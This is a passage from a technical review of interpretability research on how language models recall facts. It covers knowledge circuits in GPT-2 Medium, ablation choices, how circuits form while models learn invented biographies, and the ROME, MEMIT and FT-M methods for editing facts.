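| Occupation and gender | 226 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Name and birthplace | 276 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.57 |
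| Average | 334 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

On the facts used to build the circuits, the full model averages 0.98, so the circuits keep about three-quarters of its performance. The full model scores 1.00 on thirteen of the relations because of how the facts were selected. It scores only 0.80 on antonyms, where the filter seems not to have worked.

On the test facts, the circuits do slightly better than the full model on average. Scores rise for five relations, fall for four and stay the same for five. The higher average depends on the country and language row. Without it, the full model would average 0.46 and the circuits 0.45.

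### A few hundred edges out of 81,000

Yao and colleagues say that their circuits use less than 10% of the model's graph. By a simple count the share is far smaller. GPT-2 Medium has 384 attention heads and 24 MLP layers, which makes 410 nodes with the input and output. If each pair of connected nodes counts as one edge, and heads in the same layer have no edges between them, the total is:

$$\frac{410 \times 409}{2} - 24 \times \frac{16 \times 15}{2} = 80{,}965$$

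The largest circuit in the table then has 0.7% of the edges and the smallest 0.1%. The earlier figure of about 232,000 edges counts each head's query, key and value inputs separately.

It is remarkable that so small a part of the model can produce any answers. Random circuits score 0.00, but they are a weak baseline. A random selection of 573 of the 80,965 edges has at most about an 11% chance of containing even one unbroken path from the input to the output. Without such a path the prompt can't affect the output, so nearly any search that keeps working paths would beat this baseline. A harder comparison would use random circuits with as many complete paths as the real one.

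The edge counts also depend heavily on the method. Ou, Yao and colleagues used EAP-IG on the same model and kept 20,000 edges, 35 times as many as in the largest circuit in the table. Some of the difference may arise because EAP-IG gives a head three separate inputs, but this could account for at most a factor of three.

The rest of the gap probably comes from the search and the success measure. When two edges are interchangeable, ACDC can delete the first one it tests and keep only the second. A ranking made in one pass tends to keep both. Hit@10 is also lenient, since an answer can lose most of its probability and still be in the top ten. A figure such as 329 edges for country and language is therefore the result of one procedure and doesn't measure how much of the model the relation needs.

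### Test scores that contradict the appendix

Several test scores conflict with another table by Yao and colleagues, which lists how many facts of each relation GPT-2 Medium gets right under Hit@10. That table counts all 24 capitals as correct. The full model should therefore have scored 1.00 on any test set drawn from those 24 facts, but it scored 0.00.

Country languages and birthplaces show the same mismatch as capitals. The appendix lists all 24 languages and 29 of 31 birthplaces as correct, but their test scores are 0.16 and 0.07. For occupation and age, the test score is the higher one, at 1.00, with only 18 of 45 facts correct in the appendix. That could happen if the test facts were an easy subset, but no choice of subset can explain the scores for capitals or languages.

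A true score of 0.00 for capitals is hard to believe. In Lv and colleagues' prompts, the smaller GPT-2 Small gave the correct capital a probability of 5.53%, which is usually enough to put a token in the top ten. Perhaps the two tables used different prompt wordings, or one of the evaluations had a fault. The instructions for Yao and colleagues' code include an example run for capitals, with zero ablation, a threshold of 0.01 and 20 examples. If all 20 went into building the circuit, only four capitals would remain for testing. Such a small test set would make the score unreliable, but it wouldn't explain zero correct answers on facts that the model can recall.

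The capital row therefore can't show whether the circuit generalises. The same problem affects the most impressive result in the comparison, the rise from 0.16 to 0.75 for country languages. If the appendix is right and the model recalls all 24, the circuit fails to recall a quarter of them.

If the 24 languages were split evenly, there would be twelve test facts, each worth more than eight percentage points, and the rise would be from two correct answers to nine. A rise that large is unlikely to be luck, provided both scores come from the same facts and prompts. Small differences, such as the 0.12 drop for object and superclass, are much less certain.

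### Why a circuit might beat the full model

Yao and colleagues suggest that noise from other components makes the full model perform worse, and that isolating the circuit removes this noise. Two findings give this some support. Lv and colleagues found that the last layer of GPT-2 Small suppresses correct capital cities, and Yao and colleagues' scoring rule deletes edges that work against the answer.

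But under the same rule, a circuit could also score well without using the subject. An edge that promotes "the" or "a" after "is" competes with every content word, so removing it makes languages in general more likely. A circuit that always listed ten common languages in its top ten would often include the right one. Zero ablation could produce such a list if the remaining components carry mostly information about the type of answer. The France circuit behaved this way without its mover head, promoting Italian, English and Spanish.

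The pattern of gains partly fits this explanation. Four of the five relations whose scores rose have a country or a language as the answer, and such answers repeat across facts. Antonyms don't fit, because nearly every adjective has a different opposite. The drop to 0.13 for fruit colours doesn't fit either, because there are only a few common colours, so a circuit that had kept the type of answer should have scored well. Listing frequent answers may explain some of the gains, but it can't be the general effect of isolating a circuit.

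The birthplace row gives the best reason to doubt that the circuits reproduce what the full model does. The model scores 1.00 on the facts used to build the circuit and 0.07 on the test facts, but the circuit scores 0.57 on both. The same happens with native languages, where the circuit scores 0.76 on both sets and the model scores 1.00 and 0.50. A faithful circuit should also reproduce the model's mistakes, so a large gain over the model on test facts counts against a circuit, even if its answers are better.

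Layer normalisation is another complication, because it rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the output matrix. Suppose the full stream has length 100 and contains a component of 2 that favours "French". If deletion shrinks the stream to length 10 and the component to 1, the component is five times as large after normalisation as it was in the full model, even though half of the original signal has gone. A circuit can therefore produce the right answer from a contribution that matters little in the full model.

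Hit@10 alone can't distinguish recalling that French is spoken in France from recognizing that the answer should be a language. To separate these explanations, researchers could replace each country with a meaningless name and see whether the circuit still lists the same languages. They could also compare the correct language's score with the scores of other languages, which would cancel out any general boost to language words.

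### Heads that several relations share

Yao and colleagues found that related circuits share some heads. L21H12 appears in the circuits for cities and their countries, names and birthplaces, and countries and their languages. They describe it as storing and mapping information about countries. L7H14, the relation head that feeds the mover head in the France circuit, appears in the circuits for both official languages and official currencies. None of the critical heads they list for antonyms (L17H2, L18H1, L13H12 and L13H8) is on their lists for cities, names or work locations.

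They speculate that the shared heads respond to a topic rather than to a single relation. This makes sense for L21H12, since all three relations involve countries. It fits L7H14 less obviously, because that head's output under the logit lens includes language names such as "Arabic", which would help little with a currency. L7H14 may instead respond to "official", the word both prompts share. A prompt that asks for a country's currency without using "official" would help decide between these explanations.

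They also compared a relation with its reverse. Language models often suffer from the reversal curse: a model that gives the right object for a subject may fail to give the subject when asked about the object. For superheroes and the people behind them, Yao and colleagues chose facts that the model could answer in both directions and built a circuit for each direction. The overlap is the share of one circuit's nodes that the other also contains:

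$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|N_r \cap N_d|}{|N_d|}$$

Here $N_d$ and $N_r$ are the nodes in the direct and reverse circuits. The overlap was about 70%, and the active mover heads were identical. The researchers suggest that the model may store the related information in one place.

This evidence is weaker than it seems, partly because it comes from one relation, of which GPT-2 Medium knows only 28 facts out of 100. The overlap expected by chance also depends on the size of the circuits. If the reverse circuit contained 100 of the model's 410 nodes, a random set of the same size would overlap with it by about 24%. If it contained 287, the expected overlap would be 70%. In practice, it should be higher still, because Yao and colleagues found that their circuits use more of the lower layers, which do general processing that any prompt needs. The overlap between circuits for two unrelated relations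 would be a better baseline.

The experiment also can't explain the reversal curse, because it covers only facts for which reversal succeeds. Facts that fail in one direction would be more informative. If their direct circuits matched those of reversible facts, the fault would probably be in how the model retrieves them, and the storage could still be shared.

### The ablation method changes the result

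The table reports only what happens when everything outside the circuit is set to zero. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why this can make a component look more important than it is. Replacing a component's output deletes information about the prompt, which is the effect researchers want to measure. But the new value can also distort the computations of later components, either by making the prompt look like a different one or by creating a combination that never occurred in training. They call this second effect spoofing.

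Their remedy is to replace the component with whichever constant does the least damage. If $M(x)$ is the model's output for prompt $x$, $M_A(x, a)$ its output with component $A$ fixed at the value $a$, and $L$ the loss that measures the difference between the two, the constant is:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x \, L\big(M_A(x, a), M(x)\big)$$

Because $a^*$ is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about the particular prompt. Zeros, averages and values drawn at random from other prompts also carry none, so any damage they do beyond that of $a^*$ must come from spoofing. Random replacement can't do less damage than $a^*$, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from fixed values, and an average can't be lower than the smallest loss among them.

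On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 Small, the median component's loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of its loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of its loss under replacement with values from random prompts, and 33.0% of its loss under replacement with averages. So for a typical component, nearly nine-tenths of the apparent importance under zero ablation comes from disruption. If the same holds for fact recall, many edges in the fourteen circuits may be there because removing them gives later layers unfamiliar input, whether or not the edges carry information about the subject.

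Optimal ablation has a weakness for this purpose because Li and Janson fit the constant on prompts from a single task. If the prompts all ask for official languages, the constant could itself promote languages, and the circuit would not have to supply the answer type. Fitting the constants on a mixture of relations would partly prevent this.

The choice of ablation also affects where factual recall seems to happen. Li and Janson repeated Meng and colleagues' causal tracing experiment on GPT-2 XL but replaced the subject's embeddings with a fitted constant instead of noise. Restoring the outputs of attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% with noise. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. With the fitted constant, attention in a few late layers looks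 much more important at the last token, which supports Yao and colleagues' decision to study attention heads together with MLPs.

Tests of a finished circuit are just as sensitive to the method used. The best-known circuit for the Mary-and-John task recovers 87% of GPT-2 Small's preference for the correct name when researchers replace the outputs of the heads outside it with their averages. If they replace the connections outside it instead, the figure is close to 150%, meaning the circuit prefers the correct name more strongly than the full model does. In Pythia-2.8b, a circuit that identifies an athlete's sport works when researchers replace the connections outside it with averages, but its accuracy falls to zero when they use values from other prompts. Those values still carry another athlete's sport and push the model towards that wrong answer.

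Each ablation tests something different, so more than one can be valid. The average of 0.73 on building facts is a real result for zero ablation and Hit@10, but it may change considerably with another ablation or metric.

Yao and colleagues call their test completeness, but it measures what most researchers call faithfulness: whether the circuit, running alone, behaves like the full model. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* gives a stricter definition of completeness that Wang and colleagues proposed. A circuit $C$ is complete if, for every subset $K$ of its components, removing $K$ has nearly the same result in the circuit as in the full model $M$. With $F$ for performance on the task, this quantity should be small:

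$$\left| F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \right|$$

For the France circuit, this would mean removing the mover head L14H7 from both the circuit and the full model. If "French" disappeared from the circuit's top answers but stayed at the top in the full model, something outside the circuit would be doing what L14H7 does. Checking every subset is impractical, so Wang and colleagues sampled random ones, removed groups of heads with similar roles, and searched for the subset that produced the largest difference.

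*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) formally tested published circuits for other tasks and found that they are far from random subnetworks but only partly meet the ideal. The induction circuit, which continues a repeated sequence, passed two of the three idealised tests. Removing 20% of the edges from two of the circuits had little effect on how closely they matched the model. These circuits were found by careful manual work and were still larger than necessary, so automatically discovered circuits may well be too.

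### The same fact by more than one route

Completeness is hard to achieve if a model can compute one fact in several ways. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for alternative computations in Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). For each model, they chose 2,000 prompts that it answered correctly with a single token.

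Their method concerns the subject's position in the prompt. Take "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", to which the model should answer "German":

1. Find the earliest layer whose output at the subject's position is enough. To do this, copy that output into all later layers at the same position and check whether the model still answers "German".
2. Run the model on a matching prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and save the internal values.
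3. Starting from Merkel's embedding, skip as many layers as possible before letting one process her representation. Fill the skipped layers with the values from the Gates prompt. If the answer is still "German", the skipped layers weren't necessary.
4. Repeat from the layer just reached until no further processing of the subject is needed.

The result is a path, a list of layers that together produce the attribute. The subject's representation was sufficient after layer 4.61 on average in Llama and layer 7.97 in Qwen. The paths averaged 5.91 steps in Llama and 7.97 in Qwen, counting the embedding, so retrieving a typical fact took several layers. The paths skipped at least one layer for 33.1% of the facts in Llama and 78.6% in Qwen.

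Hochman and colleagues then let the search continue into later layers and found a different working path for 80.1% of facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ended much deeper, at layer 13.93 on average in Llama and 18.06 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, joining the start of the first path to the end of the alternative still produced the right answer.

These paths consist of whole layers at one position, so they don't correspond directly to circuits of heads and edges. They also don't show how often the model uses the deeper routes, which Hochman and colleagues acknowledge may be leftovers from training that play no part in a normal run. The depth also depends on the intervention. When the researchers filled skipped layers with earlier values of the correct subject instead of values from the other prompt, the alternative paths in Llama ended at layer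 17.73. Their greedy search can miss paths, so there may be more alternatives than they found.

When two routes are redundant, the order in which ACDC tests edges can decide which route ends up in the circuit. "A knowledge circuit for French" is therefore a safer description than "the knowledge circuit for French". The full model may still use an edge that is missing from the circuit.

### Readable circuits that misdescribe the model

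A circuit can also have a clear interpretation yet work differently from the full model. In 2026, researchers pruned small transformers built to be easy to interpret, with most of their weights fixed at zero. A circuit of about ten nodes could choose "he" or "she" to match a name. But a circuit of about 30 nodes could also do a nonsense task, choosing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, with over 95% accuracy. There was no reason for the original model to contain a mechanism for that task, so the pruning must have assembled one from unrelated parts.

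Even on the sensible task, one pruned circuit lost an attention pattern that the original model used, in which a head attended back to the name. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every word, but it still worked because the remaining value components responded strongly only to names. Someone who understood this circuit correctly would therefore have the wrong idea of how the full model does the task.

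ACDC doesn't optimise a set of nodes in the same way, and Yao and colleagues supplemented their circuits with attention patterns and ablations of individual heads. Those checks make the roles of heads such as L14H7 more credible than the edge list alone would. But the search still selects edges by their effect on the correct answer, and the gains on test facts suggest that the selected parts may work differently in isolation. A simple check would be to compare each head's attention and output in the isolated circuit with those in the full model.

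These criticisms least affect the claim that a few hundred edges, with all others set to zero, can put many known answers in GPT-2 Medium's top ten predictions. Different circuits also plausibly reuse particular heads, though no one has shown that whole circuits overlap more than they would by chance. The table doesn't establish that each relation has a unique circuit, or that the rest of the model mostly contributes noise.

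### Circuits in larger models

ACDC took one to two days per relation on GPT-2 Medium, which makes it difficult to repeat the comparison on larger models. Yao and colleagues later added EAP-IG to their software and report that it needs three to four minutes and about 57 gigabytes of graphics memory for a model with seven billion parameters, about twenty times the size of GPT-2 Medium. Speed is therefore no longer the main obstacle, but researchers still have to choose which edges to keep and which ablation to use.

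*Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (Uddin, Alam and Pasha, 2026) extracts circuits from models of up to 70 billion parameters. The circuits' nodes are learned features, as in the attribution graphs described earlier. The method groups related features into clusters, uses a second neural network to choose promising clusters, and then examines the features inside them. On arithmetic with remainders, circuits of 49 to 347 nodes preserved 91% of the models' performance.

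Those sizes aren't directly comparable to the edge counts for GPT-2 Medium, because a feature is a much smaller unit than a head or an MLP layer, and modular arithmetic, unlike a list of capitals, has a compact algorithm. Uddin and colleagues note that the features leave 15 to 20% of the variation in the models' internal values unexplained. Their circuits also omit attention heads, so they can't contain the mover and relation heads that the account of factual recall in GPT-2 depends on.

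## How circuits form when a model learns new facts

Every circuit discussed so far comes from a model that had already finished training. To study how circuits develop, Ou and colleagues continued training GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 (a Microsoft model with 1.3 billion parameters) on texts full of invented facts. They extracted circuits at successive checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). This training can change any weight, whereas the editing methods in the next section rewrite a few chosen matrices.

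### Invented people and borrowed names

Each person in the data has a name and five attributes: birth date, city, field of study, university and employer. Ou and colleagues drew the names and attributes at random, mostly from lists that ChatGPT had written. For each biography, they filled in one of 50 sentence templates per attribute and shuffled the five sentences. One biography has Liora Shane Driscoll studying agronomy and working at Google.

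Four-fifths of the people are invented. The rest have invented attributes but the names of real celebrities, who very probably appeared in the models' earlier training data. This split lets the researchers compare new facts about known entities with facts about new ones.

Most of the 50,000 people have only a few biographies, but some have as many as 27, which imitates how unevenly real text covers people. The corpus has about 10 million tokens.

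Throughout training, the circuits had a higher Hit@10 for the celebrities than for the invented people, and so did the full models. Ou and colleagues conclude that models learn new facts more efficiently when the facts relate to existing knowledge. The celebrities may also have been easier to tell apart by name, regardless of what else the model knew about them. The invented names recombine the same lists of first, middle and last names, so a model must use several parts of a name to identify a person. Repeating the test with invented people whose names share no parts would help separate these explanations.

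Related knowledge can also interfere with learning. Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, gave invented names to ordinary concepts, such as "dog", and taught models the concepts' properties. GPT-2 Large gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.575 when it learned a concept alongside the 100 most similar ones, and 0.759 alongside the 100 least similar. Prior knowledge of a subject may therefore help a model learn, while learning many similar subjects at once interferes.

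The model recalled facts about frequently mentioned people more easily. But circuits that Ou and colleagues extracted using rarely mentioned people worked about as well on frequently mentioned people as circuits extracted using the latter, and both kinds did poorly on rarely mentioned people. The two kinds of circuit seem equally capable, so the difference in recall probably comes from how well the model represents each person.

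### Measuring a circuit as it changes

Ou and colleagues scored the edges with EAP-IG and kept a fixed number of the strongest. To measure how concentrated the importance is, they turned the absolute scores into shares that add up to 1 and calculated the circuit's entropy:

$$P(e) = \frac{|S(e)|}{\sum_{e'} |S(e')|}, \qquad H = -\sum_{e} P(e) \log P(e)$$

If a circuit has four edges that all score 2, each has a share of 0.25, and the entropy is log 4, or about 1.386, the highest possible value for four edges. If the scores are 7, 1, 1 and 1, the shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.250 + 3 × 0.230, or about 0.94. Raising $e$ to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of edges, which is 4 in the equal case and about 2.6 in the unequal one.

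Lower entropy means that a few edges account for most of the total score. Since the number of edges stays fixed during training, a fall in entropy can't come from a shrinking circuit. The overall strength of the scores doesn't affect entropy, because multiplying every score by ten leaves each edge's share unchanged.

They also compared the edges at each checkpoint, $E_t$, with those in the final circuit, $E_T$, using the Jaccard similarity:

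$$J = \frac{|E_t \cap E_T|}{|E_t \cup E_T|}$$

If two circuits of 8,000 edges each share 6,000, they have 10,000 distinct edges between them, so their overlap is 6,000/10,000, or 0.6. Two random sets of 8,000 edges from GPT-2 Small would overlap by about 0.14.

### Formation, then optimisation

In all four models, entropy fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Overlap with the final circuit rose throughout, and its rise slowed at about the same time.

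| Model | Edges kept | Share of all edges | Epochs of training | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 8,000 | 25% | 25 | epoch 7 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 20,000 | 9% | 15 | epoch 4 |
| TinyLlama | 50,000 | 7% | 10 | epoch 1 |
| Phi-1.5 | 50,000 | 6% | 7 | epoch 1 |

Before the turning point, in what Ou and colleagues call the formation phase, the circuit acquires its most important nodes and edges. In the optimisation phase that follows, its layout changes less and its computations improve.

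The rising overlap is weak evidence by itself, because almost anything that changes gradually comes to resemble its final state. The change of pace is more informative. It came earlier in the larger models, but they were also trained with different learning rates and batch sizes, so size may not be the cause.

The early fall in entropy may also have a simpler explanation. At the start, the models have not learned any of the invented facts, so the edges cannot yet support recall. EAP-IG then scores the edges by their effect on a largely arbitrary preference between two answers, which may spread importance across many edges. Some of the fall may occur just because the models begin to recall the facts, which gives EAP-IG a behaviour to measure.

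Ou and colleagues also tested whether a circuit's layout affects its performance in GPT-2 Small. They took the circuit's edges at four checkpoints (the start of training, just before the turning point, just after it, and the end) and ran each fixed layout with the weights from every stage of training. With all four layouts, performance stayed flat during the formation phase and improved during the optimisation phase. By the end, Hit@10 was on average 54% higher, in relative terms, for the two later layouts than for the two earlier ones.

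The circuit's layout clearly matters, but even the starting layout performed better as the weights changed. The result also comes from one small model, whose circuit keeps a quarter of all edges.

### Deeper layers learn to extract first

The mix of attention head types changed mainly during formation. In GPT-2 Small and Medium, the share of mover heads, which bring subject information to the last token, rose from almost zero. The share of relation heads fell until the turning point, and the share of mixed heads hardly changed. After that point, all three shares were stable.

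Most of these changes took place in the middle and deeper layers, which also gained edges while the lower layers lost them. During optimisation, the logit lens began to show the correct attribute well before the last layer. Ou and colleagues infer that deeper layers first learn to extract attributes, and lower layers then learn to enrich the representation of the subject.

The rise in mover heads comes partly from how they are defined. The definition uses Chughtai and colleagues' tenfold threshold for subject heads, which few heads can meet before the model knows anything about the subject. The evidence for the claim about the lower layers is even less direct. The claim is inferred from performance improving while the layout stayed stable, but weights in any layer could have produced that improvement. Copying a person's representation from a late checkpoint into a model at the turning point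 would be a better test.

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, provide stronger evidence that extraction comes first. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on similar biographies. It quickly learned which attributes were common overall, then stopped improving for a long time before it began to learn about individuals. To find out what changed during this plateau, they saved the model's attention patterns at different points in training and imposed them on a new model, which had to learn everything else itself. When the patterns came from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau.

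In their explanation, the training error at the attribute travels back through the connections that produced the prediction. Until attention links the attribute to the person's name, little of this signal reaches the name, where the MLP layers need it to store the fact.

Ou and colleagues' models, by contrast, could already extract facts about known subjects, as GPT-2 Medium does for France. During the formation phase, they may therefore partly be adapting existing heads to new people and new kinds of sentence. Zucchet and colleagues also found that the plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others, so the uneven frequencies in Ou and colleagues' data may have sped up formation.

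Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Data Teach?*, tried to exploit this kind of order. In a 350-million-parameter model, early training aimed at one circuit improved later learning of facts. The result supports the idea only indirectly, because that circuit retrieves information from earlier in the prompt.

### Whether the new circuit lasts

After training GPT-2 Small on one set of invented facts, Ou and colleagues trained it on another, and more than 60% of the circuit's edges changed. Mixing some of the original texts into the new training data, a method called replay, reduced how much the model forgot of the first set.

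Zucchet and colleagues found that training a model on facts about new people damaged its knowledge of earlier ones within a few hundred steps, although its attention patterns changed very little. They reproduced the damage in a small network with no attention, which suggests that it occurs in the MLP layers. An edge's score can change even when attention patterns are stable, because the score depends on the information the edge carries as well as on where the heads attend.

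Yao, Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern in GPT-2 Large, where measures of circuit structure rose sharply for about 1.5 epochs and settled after about five. Concepts whose circuits depended more on a few central nodes tended to gain more during learning and lose more during later training. In GPT-2 Large, the correlations were about 0.44 for learning and 0.45 for forgetting, but in two Llama models they were only 0.15 to 0.18. The researchers also chose which concepts to replay by circuit density, the share of possible connections that a circuit contains. With a replay ratio of 0.01, GPT-2 Large retained an accuracy of 22.5%, compared with 11.8% for random replay.

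Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, did not find that circuits settled this way. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on revised Wikipedia articles and extracted circuits with Ou and colleagues' method. Overlap with the starting circuit dropped sharply after one epoch and kept falling, while the circuits' Hit@10 rose and fell. In a longer run on 100 articles, factual recall peaked at 37 to 38% in epochs 3 to 5, then fell to between 20 and 23%.

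The falling overlap is consistent with Ou and colleagues' findings, since a circuit can move away from its starting point as it approaches its final state. The unstable recall does differ from their findings, but the training method may explain it. Mousavi and colleagues updated only the query and value matrices of the attention heads and left the MLP layers unchanged. If models normally store new facts in the MLP layers, this one had to store them elsewhere.

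Their circuit test is also narrow, using one prompt about heads of state for 16 countries. It counts Karol Nawrocki and Catherine Connolly as correct answers, though both took office months after 2 January 2025, the stated download date of the articles. Unless that date is wrong, the model could not have learned from the articles that either was in office.

### Component roles during real pretraining

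In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed a larger model, OLMo-7B, through its original training. They examined 40 checkpoints and the final model, using ten relations and 160 facts. Their method traces each predicted token back through the network and keeps the components whose contribution exceeds a threshold.

Researchers classified attention heads into four groups by when they are active. General heads contribute throughout a sentence, relation-answer heads to the answers for a particular relation, and answer-specific heads only to the answers for individual facts. The fourth group is active for the names of subjects and answers.

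The number of active heads, out of 1,024, grew from 113 to 423. General heads rose from 94 to 233, relation-answer heads from 8 to 78, and answer-specific heads from 11 to 99. This growth doesn't contradict the drop in the number of relation heads in GPT-2, because Ou and colleagues classified heads by the words they read from.

Answer-specific heads changed most. At the last checkpoint before the final model, their overlap with the final set was only 0.2. But that checkpoint came after 838 billion tokens and the final model after 2.7 trillion, so the heads could have changed slowly over the more than two-thirds of training that remained.

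The MLP layers looked much more stable, and most kept a general role. Hakimi and colleagues caution that this may be an artefact because a whole MLP layer will seem general even if only some of its neurons are active for each fact.

The model also learned some kinds of fact sooner than others. It reached 80% accuracy on relations such as capitals and company headquarters after about 100 billion tokens. It needed nearly 300 billion to do the same for relations whose answer is a person's name, such as a film's director.

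These checkpoints start too late to confirm a short formation phase. The first comes after 20 billion tokens, about 80 times as many as GPT-2 Small processed in all 25 epochs of Ou and colleagues' experiment. A similar phase for common facts could have ended before then.

### Recognising a fact before recalling it

Hit@10 tests whether a model can produce an answer. A model may recognise a correct answer before it can produce it, as Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) report in *The Future of Facts*. They taught 150 invented facts to eight models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using ten paraphrases of each fact. After every epoch, they asked for the answer directly and also asked whether a proposed answer was correct. Some proposed answers were false, so a model couldn't score well by always agreeing.

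Recognition came before recall in all four model families. For a time, models could judge answers well above chance while recalling almost none of them. This gap was not visible in the training loss. When training continued on unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition declined more slowly. When the researchers changed an answer and retrained the models, the models produced the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

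Similar gaps appeared in commercial models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the correct score 50% of the time, accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88% of the time.

One plausible reason is that a yes-or-no question already contains the object, so the model only has to judge whether the subject and object belong together. For recall, it has to rank the object above the rest of the vocabulary. A circuit with a low Hit@10 during formation may therefore miss knowledge the model can already use. Davidson and colleagues did not extract circuits, so their results can't show whether recognition uses the same mover heads. Extracting circuits for both kinds of question at each checkpoint would help answer this.

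### Small models and fixed templates

Ou and colleagues tested no model above 1.3 billion parameters, and they extracted circuits with one prompt per relation, such as "lives in the city of". A different phrasing could give a very different circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, compared circuits for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 Small and found two groups of templates whose circuits shared almost no edges. If circuits for facts vary as much, the turning points may apply only to the phrasing tested, and circuits for other phrasings may develop at different times.

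Circuits also vary when researchers draw new prompts from the same templates, as Wu and colleagues confirmed for EAP-IG. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports variation between inputs even with exact interventions, and suggests circuits may have a stable core and a changing periphery. Some of the apparent change in circuits between Ou and colleagues' checkpoints could therefore be measurement noise. Researchers could estimate how much by comparing two circuits from the same checkpoint, each based on a different sample of prompts.

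The biographies are also unusually easy to learn from, because each sentence names the person and states one attribute. Ordinary articles often give a name once and continue with "she" or "the company". A model must then connect the attribute to a name several sentences back, so the extraction circuit could form more slowly.

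## Changing one fact in the weights, and what else changes

Researchers who edit a model's knowledge want to change its answer about one fact and keep all its other answers the same. The second goal has proved much harder.

### ROME: writing one pair into one matrix

Meng and colleagues designed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to change one of the middle MLP layers where they had located factual recall. It changes only the second of the layer's two matrices, $W$, which turns neuron activations into the layer's output. In GPT-2 Medium, $W$ maps 4,096 activations to 1,024 output numbers.

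They view $W$ as a store of key-value pairs. A key here is the whole pattern of activations that a subject such as "Eiffel Tower" produces, whereas Geva and colleagues used "key" for the input weights of a single neuron. The value is the output vector that $W$ returns for that key, and it carries properties of the subject. If the columns of $K$ are the stored keys and the columns of $V$ are the matching values, training has found a $W$ for which $WK \approx V$.

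Moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome takes three steps:

1. Find the key $k_*$. Run the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "Eiffel Tower", record the activations at the last token of the name in the chosen layer, and average them.
2. Find the value $v_*$. Leave the weights alone and use gradient descent to search for an output vector that makes the model answer "Rome" when it replaces the layer's output at that token. A second term in the objective keeps the model's continuations of "Eiffel Tower is a" close to the original ones, so that the tower remains a tower.
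3. Change $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C = KK^\top$ records how strongly the neurons are active, alone and together, across the stored keys. Nobody has a list of those keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text. The change to $W$ is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ cancels the denominator and gives exactly $v_*$.

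CounterFact, a dataset compiled to test the method, contains 21,919 false facts to write into a model. Each comes with paraphrases and with prompts about neighbouring subjects, which share the original object. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower out of Paris, for example, a neighbour could be the Louvre, which the model should still place in Paris. An edit passes the paraphrase test if the new object is more probable than the old one, and the neighbour test if the true object is still more probable than the new one.

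Across 7,500 single edits to GPT-2 XL, ROME passed 96.4% of the paraphrase tests and 75.4% of the neighbour tests, compared with 78.1% of the neighbour tests for the unedited model. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer passed 87.9% of the paraphrase tests and 40.4% of the neighbour tests. Fine-tuning with a cap on how far each weight could move passed 70.3% of the neighbour tests but only 48.7% of the paraphrase tests, so it had mostly learned one sentence rather than the fact.

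How much damage an edit appears to do depends on the control questions. On an older benchmark whose control questions concern randomly chosen facts, every method left accuracy between 23.2% and 24.9%, close to the unedited model's 24.2%. That benchmark did not show the severe damage that fine-tuning did to neighbours.

### MEMIT and FT-M

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to many facts at once. For each fact, their method MEMIT finds the vector that the last subject token should have at the top of a range of layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It then edits the layers in ascending order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. The change to each layer's matrix is:

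$$\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the new keys, $R$ is the difference between the target and current outputs for those keys, and $C_0$ is a weighted version of the Wikipedia statistic. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT optimise the same objective. ROME requires the edited weights to return the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT minimises a squared error, which allows some loss of accuracy on the new facts in exchange for less damage to old ones.

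FT-M, or fine-tuning with masking, is closer to normal training. It uses gradient descent to change one MLP layer, and as *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) explains, its loss covers only the answer tokens and masks out the prompt. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) introduced the method and credits Damien de Mijolla with the idea. Its loss contains no term for other facts. With $z_a$ for the logit of the wanted answer and $z_v$ for the logits of all tokens $v$, the loss at one position is:

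$$-\log p(a) = -z_a + \log \sum_v e^{z_v}$$

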